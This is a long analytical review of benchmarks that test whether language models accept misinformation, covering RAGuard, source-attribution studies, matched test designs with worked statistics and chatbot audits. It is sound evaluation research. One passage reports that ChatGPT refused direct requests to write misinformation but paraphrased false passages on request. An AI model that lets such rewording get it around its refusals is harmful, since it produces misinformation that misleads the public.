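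Search results helped Llama only with the real claims. Its AUC rose from 0.629 to 0.744 on AVeriTeC and from 0.519 to 0.733 on X-Fact, a set of fact-checked claims in 25 languages. On CounterFact, which contains simple generated claims, it fell from 0.754 to 0.743. If Llama had been tested only on claims like these, search would have seemed useless. The gains on real claims may be overstated, however, because a live search can return the published fact-check.

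A larger system shows a similar benefit from evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies on AVeriTeC of 53.2 percent for GPT-4o without evidence and 72.4 percent for InFact, a system that runs GPT-4o on an archive of web pages.

Scores also depend on whether a correct verdict needs good evidence. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that the 2025 AVeriTeC competition counted a verdict only if the system's evidence matched the reference evidence closely enough. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) reports a winning score of 0.33. Under the previous year's evidence scoring, the winner would have come fourth among the five systems that paper lists, and the fifth would have come first. Entrants could use only open models and had less than a minute per claim, so 0.33 is not the limit of what models can do.

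Some tests combine real claims with synthetic evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) uses fact-checkers' articles about 190 English claims, from which GPT-4o-mini removed sentences that gave away the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B was 80.00 percent accurate with these articles. Its accuracy fell to 55.79 percent when Shah deleted some of the most relevant sentences, and to between 16.84 and 22.11 percent when she altered details in them instead.

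Shah takes this as a warning about real misinformation campaigns, which also use subtly altered evidence. But the prompt told the model to rely on the evidence, and an article with its key facts changed may no longer refute the claim. Fact-checkers had rated 181 of the 190 claims false and none true, so the test can't distinguish a model misled by the altered evidence from one following the instruction to rely on it.

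None of these experiments included a leading model from late 2026. Scores on real claims were lower mostly because of problems in the datasets, such as missing evidence and uneven verdicts. These problems will affect newer models too, though the size of the gap may be different for them.

### RAGuard

The 2,648 political claims in RAGuard date from 2000 to 2024, and about half of them are true. To find the Reddit posts that serve as evidence, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each claim into search keywords and took up to ten Google results per claim. They used GPT-4's answers to label 2,685 of the 16,331 posts as supporting the correct verdict, 1,812 as misleading and 11,834 as unrelated.

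Eight models judged whether each claim was true or false. They answered first without documents, then with either the one post or the five posts that a search program ranked closest to the claim. In two further conditions, Zeng and colleagues skipped the search and supplied posts already linked to the claim, using either all kinds of posts or only misleading ones. Whenever a model received posts, the prompt included a warning that they might be irrelevant or wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

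| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Linked posts, all kinds | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 56.87 | 52.68 | 49.74 | 53.89 | 44.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.50 | 59.40 | 61.37 | 61.09 | 36.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.97 | 59.14 | 58.91 | 51.55 | 26.88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.06 | 56.68 | 57.59 | 52.38 | 30.57 |
| GPT-4o | 67.33 | 64.80 | 65.90 | 53.22 | 45.97 |
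| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.51 | 70.09 | 68.58 | 52.56 | 35.98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.98 | 66.88 | 57.81 | 50.06 | 38.25 |
| o4-mini | 63.67 | 62.76 | 63.14 | 51.88 | 33.39 |

Every model did best without any documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate without them, fell from 74.51 to 70.09 percent with one retrieved post and to 35.98 percent with only misleading posts. Some errors were crude, as when a model accepted a claim about 300 billion dollars because a post mentioned an unrelated cost of 300 million.

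Zeng and colleagues report that accuracy falls by an average of 46.5 percent with misleading posts, measured as a share of each model's original accuracy. This figure matches the average for seven of the models, excluding OLMo. The average for all eight is 43.5 percent, or 28.5 percentage points. The comparison is also doubtful because the original scores, measured without documents, cover the whole dataset, while only 788 claims have a misleading post. If those claims are harder than the rest, models would have done worse on them even without the posts.

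Oddly, most models fell nearly to the level of guessing when given linked posts of all kinds, although supporting posts outnumber misleading ones. If each post counted once, the misleading ones would explain only about four points of Claude's 22-point drop. Unrelated posts probably caused most of the decline, and Zeng and colleagues report that they lowered Llama 3's accuracy to 50.2 percent. A model that has to choose between true and false may answer "false" when a post gives no support, which would score about 50 percent here. That would be a different weakness from believing misinformation, but it would not explain why ordinary retrieval, which must also have returned many unhelpful posts, did much less harm.

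Zeng and colleagues also tried Corrective RAG, a method that rates the retrieved documents and searches the web when they look poor. Llama 2 scored 50.57 percent without documents and 37.24 percent with linked posts and this method. The web search ran in 70.1 percent of cases and often added general material, such as Wikipedia pages, that did little to settle a political claim. The method did not prevent the drop in score, and we don't know whether it made the drop larger, because no one has published a score for Llama 2 reading the same posts without it.

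In a human study, four people judged 64 claims, first without a post and then with one. With the posts, the two who knew little about politics became more accurate, the two experts stayed about as accurate, and the models became less accurate. The people still knew their first answers when they read the posts, and people tend to stick with an answer they have already given, whereas the models started afresh. This difference could account for some of the large gap that Zeng and colleagues see between human and machine reasoning. The paper's ethics checklist also describes the participants as members of the research team. With only 64 claims, the study can show little more than that people can judge many of these claims correctly with a misleading post in front of them.

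### Choosing test items by a model's mistakes

The lowest scores in RAGuard come from posts selected because they had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. Selecting posts this way produces low scores even when the posts have nothing in common. Suppose a model misjudges 10 percent of 1,000 posts purely by chance. It would score zero on a test made of only those 100 posts, but on a second run it would get about 90 right. If each of those posts instead contained something that misleads every model, all models would score close to zero on every run. A selected set normally contains both kinds of post, and the proportions can't be determined from the score alone.

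The labelling instructions make the effect stronger in RAGuard. GPT-4 had to agree or disagree with the claim "based on the DOCUMENT", even if the support was indirect. A post therefore counted as misleading if GPT-4 judged that it favoured a false claim or contradicted a true one, whether or not GPT-4 would have accepted the post as true. A model that followed every such post would score near zero, and a model that ignored them all would keep the accuracy it had without documents. The scores of 27 to 46 percent show only that models often followed the selected posts.

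Zeng and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the set reflects GPT-4's own failings. One is that GPT-4's labels agree with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a kappa of 0.789) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.650). That agreement doesn't remove the selection effect, because posts that three models misread in the same way are the ones a fourth is most likely to misread too.

The other reply is that if the set targeted GPT-4's weaknesses, GPT-4o should have lost the most accuracy, but it was the least affected commercial model. It lost 31.7 percent of its original accuracy, compared with about half for Claude and Gemini. This is evidence against that narrow charge, but GPT-4o is a different model from GPT-4, and it was given a warning that the posts might be wrong, which the labelling instructions did not include.

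Claims chosen to be hard for particular models can also become easier as models change. For FEVER 2.0, competitors wrote claims to defeat models trained on FEVER. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, a model trained on FEVER scored 96.47 percent on FEVER and 72.58 percent on the competitors' claims. Qwen 3.5 9B, a later model, scored 81.0 percent on FEVER and 74.2 percent on FEVER 2.0. With about 100 claims in each sample, that gap could be due to chance.

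### Ordinary retrieval from Reddit

The objection about selection does not apply to the results for one and five retrieved posts. The search program chose posts by their similarity to the claim, without using the labels, so GPT-4's mistakes had no influence on what the models read. All eight models did worse in both conditions than without documents, by an average of 3.4 points with one post and 4.6 with five. The smallest drops, such as 0.5 and 0.9 points for o4-mini, are within the range of chance, but a drop in all 16 comparisons is outside it.

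Adding more posts did not consistently worsen the models' performance. Four models did better with five posts than with one, while DeepSeek R1 fell a further nine points.

Zeng and colleagues report that retrieving one post per claim returned a misleading post for 21.3 percent of claims, and retrieving five returned at least one for 44.8 percent. The second figure is higher than the 29.8 percent of claims that have a misleading post of their own. Either the count includes posts that were misleading about a different claim, which may be harmless for the claim being checked, or the percentages cover only the 788 claims with a misleading post. In the second case, the rates for the whole dataset would be about 6 and 13 percent. Neither version measures how often real users would be exposed to misleading posts, because they also ask about subjects other than presidential candidates and search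 sources other than Reddit.

The main limit on RAGuard's retrieval result is that the evidence came only from Reddit. A normal web search about a candidate's claim would also return news reports, official statistics and often a fact-check. DRUID's searches, for example, were not confined to one site. RAGuard supports the conclusion that these eight models would have done better without Reddit posts, but not the broader suggestion in the paper's title, *Worse than Zero-shot?*, that retrieval in general may do more harm than good.

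Other political tests have found the opposite when the documents were better. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models scored an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Curated documents improved every standard model's score, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine of them. Because curated documents can raise scores by containing the verdict, 0.90 probably overstates how well GPT-4o would do on new claims. The Reddit results probably understate how well a system with access to the whole web would do. The newest model tested on RAGuard dates from April 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on later models.

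## Designing a test that isolates who wrote the falsehood

Suppose a model accepts 20 percent of the falsehoods in a natural benchmark and 45 percent of those in a synthetic one. The 25-point gap may arise because the synthetic claims are easier to believe, not because their wording is more convincing. If the difference in claims alone adds 30 points, the synthetic wording lowers acceptance by 5 points. Larger benchmarks would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it.

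At least six things tend to change along with provenance.

| Factor | How natural and synthetic falsehoods tend to differ |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Fact-checkers choose claims they can refute. Programs choose replacements at random, and language models can revise evidence until it looks credible. |
| Register | People post rumours, worries and personal stories. Generators mostly write encyclopedia entries and news reports. |
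| Named source | A forum post often cites nobody. A generated passage often cites an official website or an expert. |
| Familiarity | A model may have learned a viral claim and its debunking in training, but not a claim that someone has just invented. |
| Length | A post may be one sentence long. A generated passage may run to several hundred words. |
| Task instruction | Misinformation tests usually ask whether a text is true. Knowledge-conflict tests often tell the model to answer from the text. |

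Several of these factors usually change at once, as they did between the hospital notes and the Reddit myths in the Mount Sinai study, so ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. Kanaan and colleagues used the same five subjects for their generated stories and their archived fact-checks. The gap in ratings between real news and archived false claims was at least 1.91 points in every subject, far wider than any model's overall gap for the generated stories, so the mix of subjects can't explain why the gaps differ. Because format, source and verifiability still differed, Kanaan and colleagues conclude only that the two collections differ, not that machine authorship makes a text more deceptive.

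### Plausibility and task

Sun and colleagues kept the question fixed and varied how believable the contradiction was. In one item, the model's own answer is that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and the implausible one is that they came from a dance party a witch held among tiny aliens.

GPT-5.2's accuracy when answering from memory was about 38 points lower with plausible contradictions than with implausible ones. The gap between the hospital notes and the Reddit myths is about the same size, so plausibility alone could produce a gap that large.

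The effect was much smaller in a different task. Sun and colleagues also gave models two passages, one that agreed with their memory and one that contradicted it, and expected them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with an implausible contradiction and 59.7 with a plausible one, a difference of 6.9 points. Across the six models tested, the difference ranged from 1.8 to 13.2 points. These scores use a different measure from the memory task, so the comparison is rough. Changing the strength of the instructions within a task changed the scores but not the order of the passage types.

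The experiment doesn't isolate plausibility completely. The plausible passages are original texts from existing datasets, including WikiContradict, whereas GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by degrading a passage that agreed with the model, so the two sets differ in machine editing as well as plausibility. GPT-4o could have edited every contradiction by also rewriting the plausible passages without making them less believable. The plausible answers also count as acceptable in the datasets, so many of them are probably true, and a model that switches to one hasn't necessarily accepted a falsehood.

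### The named source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026; not the team that built VitaminC) isolated the effect of the source by inventing all the facts. The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, each with a small table of details, and made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagree about one detail. In one pair, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. No model could know the answer from training. When no sources were given for the tables, the 13 open models chose the altered detail 48.7 to 53.6 percent of the time, so the two versions were about equally plausible.

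The researchers then attributed each table to a fictional government agency, newspaper, person or social media user, and measured

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone}),$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability the model gives to the detail in table A. If that probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when table A cites a registry and table B a social media user, the preference for the registry is 15 points. They showed every pair in both orders, because many models favour an answer for its position.

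Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, citing a government agency gave an advantage of 29.6 points over a table marked as having no source, but only 3.4 points over one citing a social media user. At least for this model, having a source mattered far more than which source it was. A rewriter that adds "officials say" to an unsourced rumour could therefore change the result even if machine wording had no effect.

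Repetition could reverse these preferences. When two social media users supplied identical tables and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, the average preference shifted by 33.90 points towards the users. It shifted almost as much, by 30.04 points, when the same user's table appeared twice. Listing both users above a single table shifted it by only 6.17 points. The models responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people who agreed. A popular rumour may reach a search system in many copies, so a fair comparison needs the same number of copies of each version.

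Another of their controls is worth copying. Models preferred newspapers with a high circulation, possibly only because the numbers were larger. When the researchers relabelled the same numbers as article IDs, the preference disappeared.

These effects may be larger than a tester would see with ordinary text. The models had to choose between two equally plausible details without step-by-step reasoning, so the source was almost the only basis for choosing. The tests included none of the leading models from late 2026.

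A source label is also different from actual authorship. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 machine-written statements on contested subjects. The prompts named various authors or none. When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18 percent overall and by 24.43 percent on politics and international relations. On those subjects, o3-mini's agreement fell by 2.64 percent. The statements were mostly opinions, so this isn't evidence about accepting falsehoods, but it shows that a test of actual authorship has to leave the author unstated or state the same author for every version.

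### Style, wording and length

MISBENCH varies style while keeping each claim the same. Llama 3 70B rewrote each passage as a Wikipedia entry, a scientific reference, a technical text, a news report, a blog post and a text in confident language. Each of the 431,113 questions has 18 false passages and 6 true ones, so about 7.8 million of the 10,346,712 passages are false, although the benchmark's abstract describes them all as misinformation.

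Peng and colleagues found that on questions about a single fact, the Wikipedia and scientific styles misled models more easily. On questions that combined two facts, news reports and confident language misled them more. They normalised the results in their charts to make the differences between styles easier to see, so a tester can't tell from the charts whether changing the style would change an acceptance rate by one point or by twenty.

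Style also changed how closely a passage matched the question. For single facts, the longest run of words shared by a passage and its question averaged about 3.5 words in the three formal styles and 2.8 in the others. The Wikipedia versions may therefore have misled models partly by repeating the question's wording. According to the paper's processing log, the automatic checks ran before the style rewriting, so they couldn't catch a rewrite that lost or changed its claim. One model wrote all the passages, so MISBENCH compares styles rather than human and machine authors.

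*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on machine rewording. A language model reworded claims from scientific papers, and 11 open models then judged whether a table or figure supported each claim. Accuracy mostly stayed the same. Correcting the grammar changed the average probability that a model gave to "supported" by no more than 2.6 points in any model. Making the tone more cautious raised it by 1.8 to 6.2 points for claims the evidence supported and by 2.4 to 9.0 points for claims it refuted. Part of that rise is reasonable, because "roughly 13 percent" is easier to support than "13 percent".

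Rewording had a larger effect on school science questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 points. Some of the difference between a post and its rewrite may therefore come from the rewording itself, no matter who does it.

The test should also control for length. Sun and colleagues lengthened some of their plausible contradictions by adding explanations. For comparison, they made versions that repeated the original passage to about the same length. On questions that models had to answer from the passage alone, repetition helped at least as much as the explanations. A long synthetic passage could likewise be more effective than a short post just because it states the falsehood more often.

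### A matched design

To build a matched comparison, researchers start with natural false claims and create other versions of each one. They should choose the claims at random from a larger set rather than pick ones a model got wrong. The invented example below concerns lead in tap water, which boiling does not remove.

| Form | False text | True control |
|---|---|---|
| Original post | "my nan boils hers ten mins, gets all the lead out, dont waste money on a filter" | "boil notice here again, one minute at a rolling boil kills the germs" |
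| Model's rewrite | "Boiling tap water for ten minutes removes all the lead, so buying a filter is a waste of money." | "Our area has another boil notice. One minute at a rolling boil kills the germs." |
| Edited passage | A health agency's page on lead, changed to say that boiling removes it | The same page with a harmless change of wording |

In an early experiment on human readers, machine-written misinformation was harder to spot mostly because the model had been told to make it more convincing. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, asked ten people to judge false news items drawn from PolitiFact. They spotted 40.7 percent of the items that people had written and 38.4 percent of those that ChatGPT had paraphrased with an instruction to keep the content the same. That 2.3-point difference is well within the range of chance, and four of the ten people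 did better on the paraphrases. The group spotted only 24.2 percent when ChatGPT had been told to make the text more convincing, with a serious and calm style.

The tester should therefore instruct the rewriter to keep the claim, its certainty, its length and any named source, and to add no evidence. The rewriter should also be a different model from the one under test, because Sun and colleagues warn that a model may do better on texts from a similar model. Using two rewriters shows whether the result depends on the choice of rewriter. If a rewriter refuses a claim, the tester has to drop that claim from every form of the test. In 2023, ChatGPT refused none of Chen and Shu's 100 requests to paraphrase false passages, but it refused 95 of 100 direct requests to write misinformation.

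People then need to check that each rewrite makes the same claim as the post. Annotators in Wu and colleagues' experiment judged that 81.8 percent of the rewrites they checked had kept the original meaning, although they often disagreed about which ones had not. At that rate, a tester would need about 490 claims to get 400 usable pairs.

*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-made misinformation, includes a suitable instruction for producing the edited passage: change one key fact in a real article and keep everything else accurate. The change should produce the same false claim that the post makes. When no true passage allows this, the tester can use a different falsehood on the same subject, but the passage and the post will then also differ in what they claim.

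The true controls go through the same process because machine wording would otherwise indicate that a text was false. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023) criticises earlier work for assuming that all machine-generated news is fake, and includes machine-paraphrased true news in its experiments. *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) found that detectors had overfitted to the features of machine-written fakes, and tried to correct this by adding 8,300 ChatGPT-paraphrased true articles. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) uses a similar control for register, rewriting true entertainment stories as hard news while keeping their core claims.

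The model answers the same question with each text and once with no text as a baseline, so each comparison measures something different.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original post and model's rewrite | Does machine wording change how often the model accepts the claim? |
| Model's rewrite and a person's paraphrase | Does it matter that a machine did the rewording? |
| Model's rewrite and edited passage | Does placing the claim in a mostly true document change acceptance? |
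| Original post and edited passage | Would a typical synthetic test give the same acceptance rate as natural text? |
| False and true texts in the same form | Can the model tell them apart in that register? |

The person's paraphrase is optional, but without it the tester can't separate the effect of machine authorship from that of rewording in general. Comparing the original post with the edited passage is most useful to someone who already relies on synthetic tests. It is the weakest comparison for finding a cause, because wording, register, length and surrounding detail all change together. The tester should choose one main comparison before running anything, since making several raises the odds of a striking result by chance.

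### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, each of 400 false claims appears both as an original post and as a model's rewrite of that post. The model under test accepts 72 of the posts and 104 of the rewrites.

| | Rewrite accepted | Rewrite rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post accepted | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| Post rejected | 60 | 268 | 328 |
| Total | 104 | 296 | 400 |

The acceptance rates are 18 percent for the posts and 26 percent for the rewrites. Only the 88 claims on which the model's two responses differ affect the gap. Let $b$ be the 60 claims accepted only as rewrites, $c$ the 28 accepted only as posts, and $n$ the 400 pairs. The difference is

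$$d = \frac{b - c}{n} = \frac{60 - 28}{400} = 0.08,$$

and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of claims to another, is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{88 - 2.56}}{400} \approx 0.0231.$$

The rewrites raised acceptance by 8 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, either way, so it runs from about 3.5 to 12.5 points.

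If the posts and rewrites had covered two separate sets of 400 claims, the same rates would have given an interval of about 2.3 to 13.7 points. Without pairing, the tester would need about 640 claims in each set to match the precision of the paired design. The sample size is the number of claims, not the number of texts or model runs. Running each text several times reduces random variation in the model's answers but doesn't add claims. Several posts that repeat one rumour should count as a single group.

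The 8-point difference could mean that machine wording makes falsehoods harder to recognise, or only that the model accepts more posts, true or false, when they are in machine wording. Suppose the model also accepts 300 of 400 true posts and 332 of their 400 rewrites, a rise from 75 to 83 percent. Discrimination, measured by $d'$, is then about 1.6 for both forms, while the criterion $c$ (not the count in the table) falls from 0.12 to −0.16. The model accepts machine-worded posts more readily but tells true from false equally well. If it had instead accepted 75 percent of the true rewrites, $d'$ would have fallen to 1.3, and the rewrites would have made falsehoods harder to recognise.

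The 8-point increase also doesn't show that a machine's involvement was responsible, since paraphrasing had an effect of about the same size on school science questions. If a person's paraphrases of the same 400 posts also raised acceptance to 26 percent, the likely cause would be the loss of the original wording. If acceptance stayed at 18 percent, that would suggest the cause was something specific to the machine's text.

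### What matching cannot fix

Rewriting removes some of what makes a text natural. The post about lead mentions a grandmother, lacks some punctuation and includes a complaint about money. The model's rewrite keeps the claim and the advice but drops the grandmother, who may have made the story believable or made it sound like hearsay. If the rewriter is told to keep her, the typos and the tone, the new text is so close to the original that there is little left to test. No amount of rewriting is neutral, so any result applies only to the rewriter and instruction used.

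Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, partly correct for unwanted changes by rewriting a text twice and comparing the two rewrites. They studied reward models, which score other models' responses, and used GPT-4o to change one feature of a text at a time. GPT-4o also corrected typos without being asked. In one film review full of typos, the requested change should not have affected the score, but the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the original feature, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests an effect of two points.

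Rewriting a text twice can isolate the effect of a feature such as register. A tester can have a model turn a forum post into a hospital note, then turn the note back into a forum post, and compare the note with the second post. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that they affect the score independently of the feature. But it can't isolate authorship, because a machine wrote both of the texts being compared. The corrected typos that Reber and colleagues want to cancel out are part of the difference between human and machine text.

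Some natural misinformation has no single claim for a synthetic version to match. The posts in RAGuard often mislead through framing, omission and slant, and a rewriter told to preserve the claim may produce a true sentence. A tester who drops such posts is left with falsehoods that fit in one sentence, which already resemble synthetic items the most. It is better to report how many posts were dropped, since a high number means the comparison leaves out much of the natural collection.

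Even when a post and its rewrite make the same claim, the post may be more familiar to the model. The post, or an article quoting it, may have been in the training data, while the rewrite is new. Using newer posts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The experiment's largest omission is the choice of claim. Every pair starts with something a person really claimed, so the experiment measures how wording affects a model's response to natural claims. If the available benchmark consists of invented claims, such as Mary Quant guarding the gates of heaven, the experiment can't show how a model would respond to natural misinformation, and it would be a mistake to subtract 8 points from the benchmark's acceptance rate. Asking people to write posts making the invented claims wouldn't solve this, because they would be writing for a test and the posts would still be synthetic falsehoods.

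## Estimating robustness in deployment

Someone about to release a system wants to know how often it will repeat or act on falsehoods in use. A synthetic test may be the only evidence available at that point, but it can give the wrong failure rate, rank models in the wrong order, point to the wrong causes of failure, or overstate or understate how much a defence helps. A test can be badly wrong on one of these and accurate on another, so each needs its own evidence.

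### Rates, rankings, causes and defences

To check the failure rate, a tester runs the system, with its deployment prompt and tools, on both the synthetic items and a random sample of the falsehoods it receives in real traffic. The two acceptance rates may differ greatly, as Gemini's did between constructed notices and real text messages in Kanaan and colleagues' experiment.

A wrong rate does little damage if the aim is only to choose between models and the test puts them in the right order. Checking the order requires results for the same models on natural and synthetic items. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree:

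$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The five models in Kanaan's experiment came in the same order on constructed notices and on text messages, so $\rho$ is 1, even though Gemini's two rates were so far apart. On fact-checked claims, two neighbouring models swapped places, which gives $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Unrelated orders of five models would agree at least that well only about 4 percent of the time. Those notices therefore ranked the models well, although Gemini was so much more cautious than the others that any reasonable test would have put it first.

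Synthetic tests can also rank the same models differently. *MisinfoBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models seven tasks involving false text. GPT-4o recognised every question with a false premise, such as how elephants use electricity to stun their prey, while Mistral 7B recognised 89.44 percent and a small DeepSeek model 62.9 percent. In another task, the models received a sensible question with fabricated evidence and an instruction to answer from that evidence, and scored only if they answered truthfully anyway. GPT-4o did so 10.48 percent of the time, Mistral 18.1 percent and the DeepSeek model 28.57 percent, which reverses the order. The second task probably penalises models for following instructions. A developer has to decide which task is closer to the deployed system's work before using either ranking.

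To compare the causes of real failures and test failures, a tester can sort a sample of each into the same categories, then remove one suspected cause from both settings and see whether failures fall by a similar amount. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports a study that sorted chatbots' failures on ordinary news questions. In February 2026, the researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories and collected 1,497 wrong answers, which three language models classified. In 38.8 percent of them, the chatbot had not found anything relevant enough, and in 32.7 percent it had answered from a different source on the same subject. For instance, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and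 answered 10. When a chatbot did find the right article, it almost always answered correctly.

Most of the tests in earlier sections give the model a passage, so they can't produce either of these errors. A developer who relied on those tests would work on how the model reads passages, even though the larger problem might be which passages it finds.

The fourth check is to apply a defence to natural falsehoods and measure how much it reduces failures and how much it worsens performance on true text. Results so far are mixed. Prompts that brought models close to a perfect score on CounterFact helped little on longer passages, but training on generated notices reduced harmful actions on real scams.

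Researchers in image recognition faced the same problem some years earlier. They had tested models on photographs with added noise, blur or simulated bad weather, and had developed training methods that improved the scores. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether these gains carried over to natural changes, such as a new set of photographs of the same kinds of object. They evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. Because models that are more accurate on standard images tend to be more accurate on changed ones too, they measured what they called effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the changed images minus the accuracy that its score on the standard images would predict. For example, if models that score 75 percent on standard images typically score 63 percent on new ones, a model that scores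 75 percent on the standard images and 66 percent on the new ones has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

In image classifiers, robustness to synthetic distortions often brought little or no robustness to natural changes, and most of the training methods gave no protection against natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of images, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap. These results are a precedent rather than evidence about language models, and blurring a photograph is very different from inventing a rumour. The correction for general ability would also be useful for language models. If the same models do well on synthetic and natural falsehoods, they may simply be better models overall, and a defence that improves the synthetic score might still do nothing for the natural one.

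### Exposure and acceptance

Even a perfectly accurate acceptance rate doesn't tell a developer how often the system will fail, because that also depends on how often it meets falsehoods. The expected number of failures per query is

$$F = \sum_k e_k a_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the exposure rate for falsehoods of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the acceptance rate for that kind.

If a hypothetical system encounters a falsehood in 5 percent of queries and accepts 10 percent of those falsehoods, it fails 0.5 times per 100 queries. If it accepts 45 percent, it fails 2.25 times. A synthetic test that gave an acceptance rate of 45 percent when the true rate was 10 percent would therefore overstate the failure rate by a factor of 4.5. If the developer had also guessed the 5 percent exposure rate and the true figure was 0.5 percent, the estimate would be too high by a further factor of 10.

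| Exposure rate | Failures per 100 queries at 10% acceptance | Failures per 100 queries at 45% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The true value is 0.05. Using the wrong acceptance rate alone raises the estimate to 0.225, and using the wrong exposure rate alone raises it to 0.5, an error more than twice as large.

Errors of that size in exposure are easy to make. Guo and colleagues found that about 1 in 500 WildChat conversations was relevant to their search for false assumptions, while RAGuard's search returned a misleading post for 21.3 percent of claims, a rate about a hundred times higher. The two figures measure different things, and each is reasonable in its own setting, but an estimate based on the wrong one would be useless however good the acceptance test was.

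Adding up several kinds of falsehood can also change a developer's priorities. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Kind of falsehood | Exposure | Acceptance | Failures per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral claims that fact-checkers have covered | 0.2% | 30% | 6 |
| Honest errors on ordinary web pages | 3% | 40% | 120 |
| Fraudulent payment requests | 0.05% | 5% | 0.25 |

A perfect defence against viral claims would prevent only 6 of about 126 failures, even though viral claims make up most of the natural benchmarks. The order changes again if some failures do more harm than others. If one fraudulent payment does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary errors, the 0.25 fraudulent payments in the table count as 250 ordinary errors, more than all the other failures combined.

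Each kind has to be narrow enough for a single acceptance rate to describe it. A system that finds a rumour together with its debunking will accept the rumour less often than one that finds the rumour alone, so the two cases are better treated as separate kinds, each with its own exposure rate.

Measuring exposure takes a lot of reading. A test with 400 falsehoods and an acceptance rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 2.9 points, or 29 percent of the rate itself. Estimating an exposure rate of 0.2 percent with the same relative precision requires finding about 44 cases, which means checking roughly 22,000 randomly chosen queries and the material retrieved for them. A keyword search can reduce the work, but it misses falsehoods that nobody thought to search for.

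The Stanford experiment shows how much a model's accuracy in deployment could depend on how often users' questions contain false details. Over four days, the researchers also inserted one subtle false detail into questions from the US and Canadian set. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 percent on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 19.0. If one real question in twenty contained such a mistake, GPT-5's overall accuracy would fall by between 3 and 4 points, and if half of them did, it would fall by more than 34. Stanford HAI states that users frequently ask imperfect questions. They surely do, but nobody counted how many of those questions contain an error of this kind.

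The altered questions don't show which model is best either. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of the questions correctly. Grok flagged 59 percent but answered the most questions correctly, because its search often found the correct facts anyway.

### Audits of public chatbots

Audits test the whole product, including its search, on false claims in circulation. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and catalogues false claims, runs a recurring audit. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round gives every chatbot 30 prompts, which present each of 10 false claims in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it includes a caveat.

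NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of responses in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, so the share of correct debunkings must have risen from 51 to 65 percent. A user who wanted a claim refuted was therefore better served in 2025. Among the prompts the chatbots did answer, the share of false answers rose from about 26 to 35 percent, which is much less than a doubling.

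The result also depends on the month chosen. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20 percent for July 2025, so the rate rose 15 points in the following month, almost as much as in the whole year. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a little over 28 percent for January 2026. Each round tests ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeats adds 10 points, and it would be rash to read a trend into these numbers.

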